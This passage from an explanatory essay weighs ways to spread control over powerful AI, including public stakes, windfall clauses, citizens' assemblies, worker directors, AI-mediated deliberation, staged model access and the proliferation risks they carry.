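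- Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that the government would have a reason never to let the companies fail. Norway's experience suggests that even a small shareholder can feel this pressure.
- Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies want a public stake as insurance against regulation. A legislature might hesitate to fine a company whose profits paid for its voters' dividends.

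Owning shares also doesn't always bring control. Half of Anthropic's ordinary shares would carry only about a quarter of the votes on most matters, because of its founders' special share. Sanders wants a seven-member commission to use the fund's votes to block harmful decisions. The president would nominate the commission's members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. If the president could also dismiss them at will, he or she might gain great influence over every large AI company.

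Companies could instead promise in advance to share any exceptional profits. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) suggest that a company give away 1% of its profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. In their example, a company with annual profits of $5 trillion in a $268 trillion world economy would owe about $488 billion. Such a promise could help people in countries that cannot tax the company. But O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax might be better overall and that companies might find ways to avoid keeping the promise. Recipients would also have no say in how the company used its AI.

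### Choosing citizens by lot

Carvalho proposes choosing some legislators and minor officials at random from the population, a practice known as sortition. He says government has to do things that benefit everyone, such as running a good health service, and also settle conflicts between people who want different things. Random selection gives up some expertise, which makes the first task harder, but the people selected have no campaign donors to favor when they settle conflicts. He expects AI to supply much of the expertise, and conflicts between a narrow elite and everyone else to become more serious.

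Ancient Athens chose many officials by lot, and several countries still choose juries that way. But sortition has not always prevented oligarchy. The Medici family dominated fifteenth-century Florence even though the city drew officials' names from bags, because the family's allies controlled which names went in. Lobbyists could also approach citizens after their selection, and legislators who never face re-election have less reason to explain themselves to voters.

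Modern citizens' assemblies usually only advise. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens heard experts and campaigners in 2016 and 2017 and recommended much wider access to abortion. The government held a referendum in 2018, and 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. In France, 150 citizens drew up proposals on climate change after President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter". The government weakened or rejected many of them, and the members later gave its response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. An assembly on AI would therefore need to be guaranteed beforehand that its recommendations would go to a vote in parliament or a referendum, for example.

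### What happens when companies consult the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for an AI model. About half of the resulting principles matched Anthropic's own. A model that Anthropic trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in tests than one trained on the company's, and was about as capable. Anthropic later drew on the results to add a principle about respecting disability rights to the rules for Claude, but it decided which results to use and was not obliged to use any.

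In 2009 Facebook began letting users vote on changes to its policies, and promised that the result would be binding if 30% took part. In 2012 about 670,000 people voted, and 88% opposed the company's plans, which included ending these votes. Facebook had about a billion users, so turnout was far below the threshold, and the company went ahead. A company that sets the conditions for a vote can make it almost impossible for users to overrule it.

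Employees could have seats on the board instead. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers fill half the seats on the supervisory board, but the chair, whom shareholders can choose, normally breaks ties. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, 2021) examines a 1994 reform that ended a requirement for newly formed smaller companies to give workers a third of the seats. Worker representation did not raise wages or discourage investment. Companies with worker directors used more capital per worker, so board seats alone seem unlikely to stop automation.

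Worker directors would at least learn about dangerous projects early and could ask questions that executives would rather avoid. But they may not share the public's interests, as OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 when they helped to overturn the board's decision to fire Sam Altman. They would also represent fewer people if AI did more of the company's work.

### Using AI to help people deliberate

AI could help large groups of citizens take part in decisions. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces research on systems that check facts, summarise comments and point out contradictions. Other systems help people unused to official language turn their experiences into arguments.

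The largest trial of an AI mediator involved more than 5,000 people in Britain. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, published the results in 2024. Members of small groups each wrote an opinion on a political question. The AI drafted group statements, predicted how each member would rank them and revised the top-ranked one in response to the members' criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

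That is a modest advantage over human mediators, but software can serve thousands of groups at once. However, the participants wrote to a machine rather than talking to one another, so the trial doesn't show that AI can replace the trust people build in person. A mediator that decides which compromises people see could also influence the result. An assembly discussing whether to break up Google should not rely on a mediator that Google controls, unless outsiders can inspect it and compare its summaries with those of other systems.

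### Can power be spread without spreading danger?

Many of these measures would put powerful AI in more hands, which could make accidents and attacks more likely. If each organisation with a dangerous model had a 1% chance a year of misusing it or letting somebody steal it, the chance that at least one did would be about 5% with five organisations and 40% with fifty. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and users can often remove its safeguards. With more competitors, developers may also feel more pressure to release models before testing them properly.

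A single developer could be more careful, but it might not choose to be. If it misused its AI, nobody else would have a comparable system to resist with. Outsiders would also find fewer of its mistakes. Carvalho accepts that security may require some limits on who can develop and use AI, but only if the limits are truly necessary and the public has deliberated on them.

This conflict is less severe if control over a model is separate from access to it. A thousand citizens could help decide how a company uses its model without any of them receiving a copy. Public funds, worker directors and citizens' assemblies can spread influence in this way, while open-weight models spread the capability. Breaking up a company might also spread the capability, but only to its successors, if each needs its own copy.

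Developers can also widen access in stages. They might first give a model with strong hacking abilities to people who repair software, then offer it to the public with safeguards, and publish its weights only once defences have improved. This gives defenders limited time, since the best open-weight models have been only months behind the best closed ones. Staged access also gives power to whoever decides which organisations qualify for early access, so a public body should set the criteria and hear appeals.

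Several governments could run the most dangerous AI research together, with no member able to use the results alone. That would prevent one president or chief executive from controlling the research, but disagreement among members could delay an urgent decision. Countries outside the project would have reason to fear its members, and would probably want a share of the benefits before agreeing not to compete.

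Competition law could make it harder for AI companies to be cautious. An agreement among rivals to slow development, such as the one Altman and Brockman proposed, might look like an illegal cartel because it would restrict what they produce. A legislature could create a narrow exemption that requires a public agency to approve the agreement's terms and make sure the companies aren't also fixing prices or keeping out newcomers.
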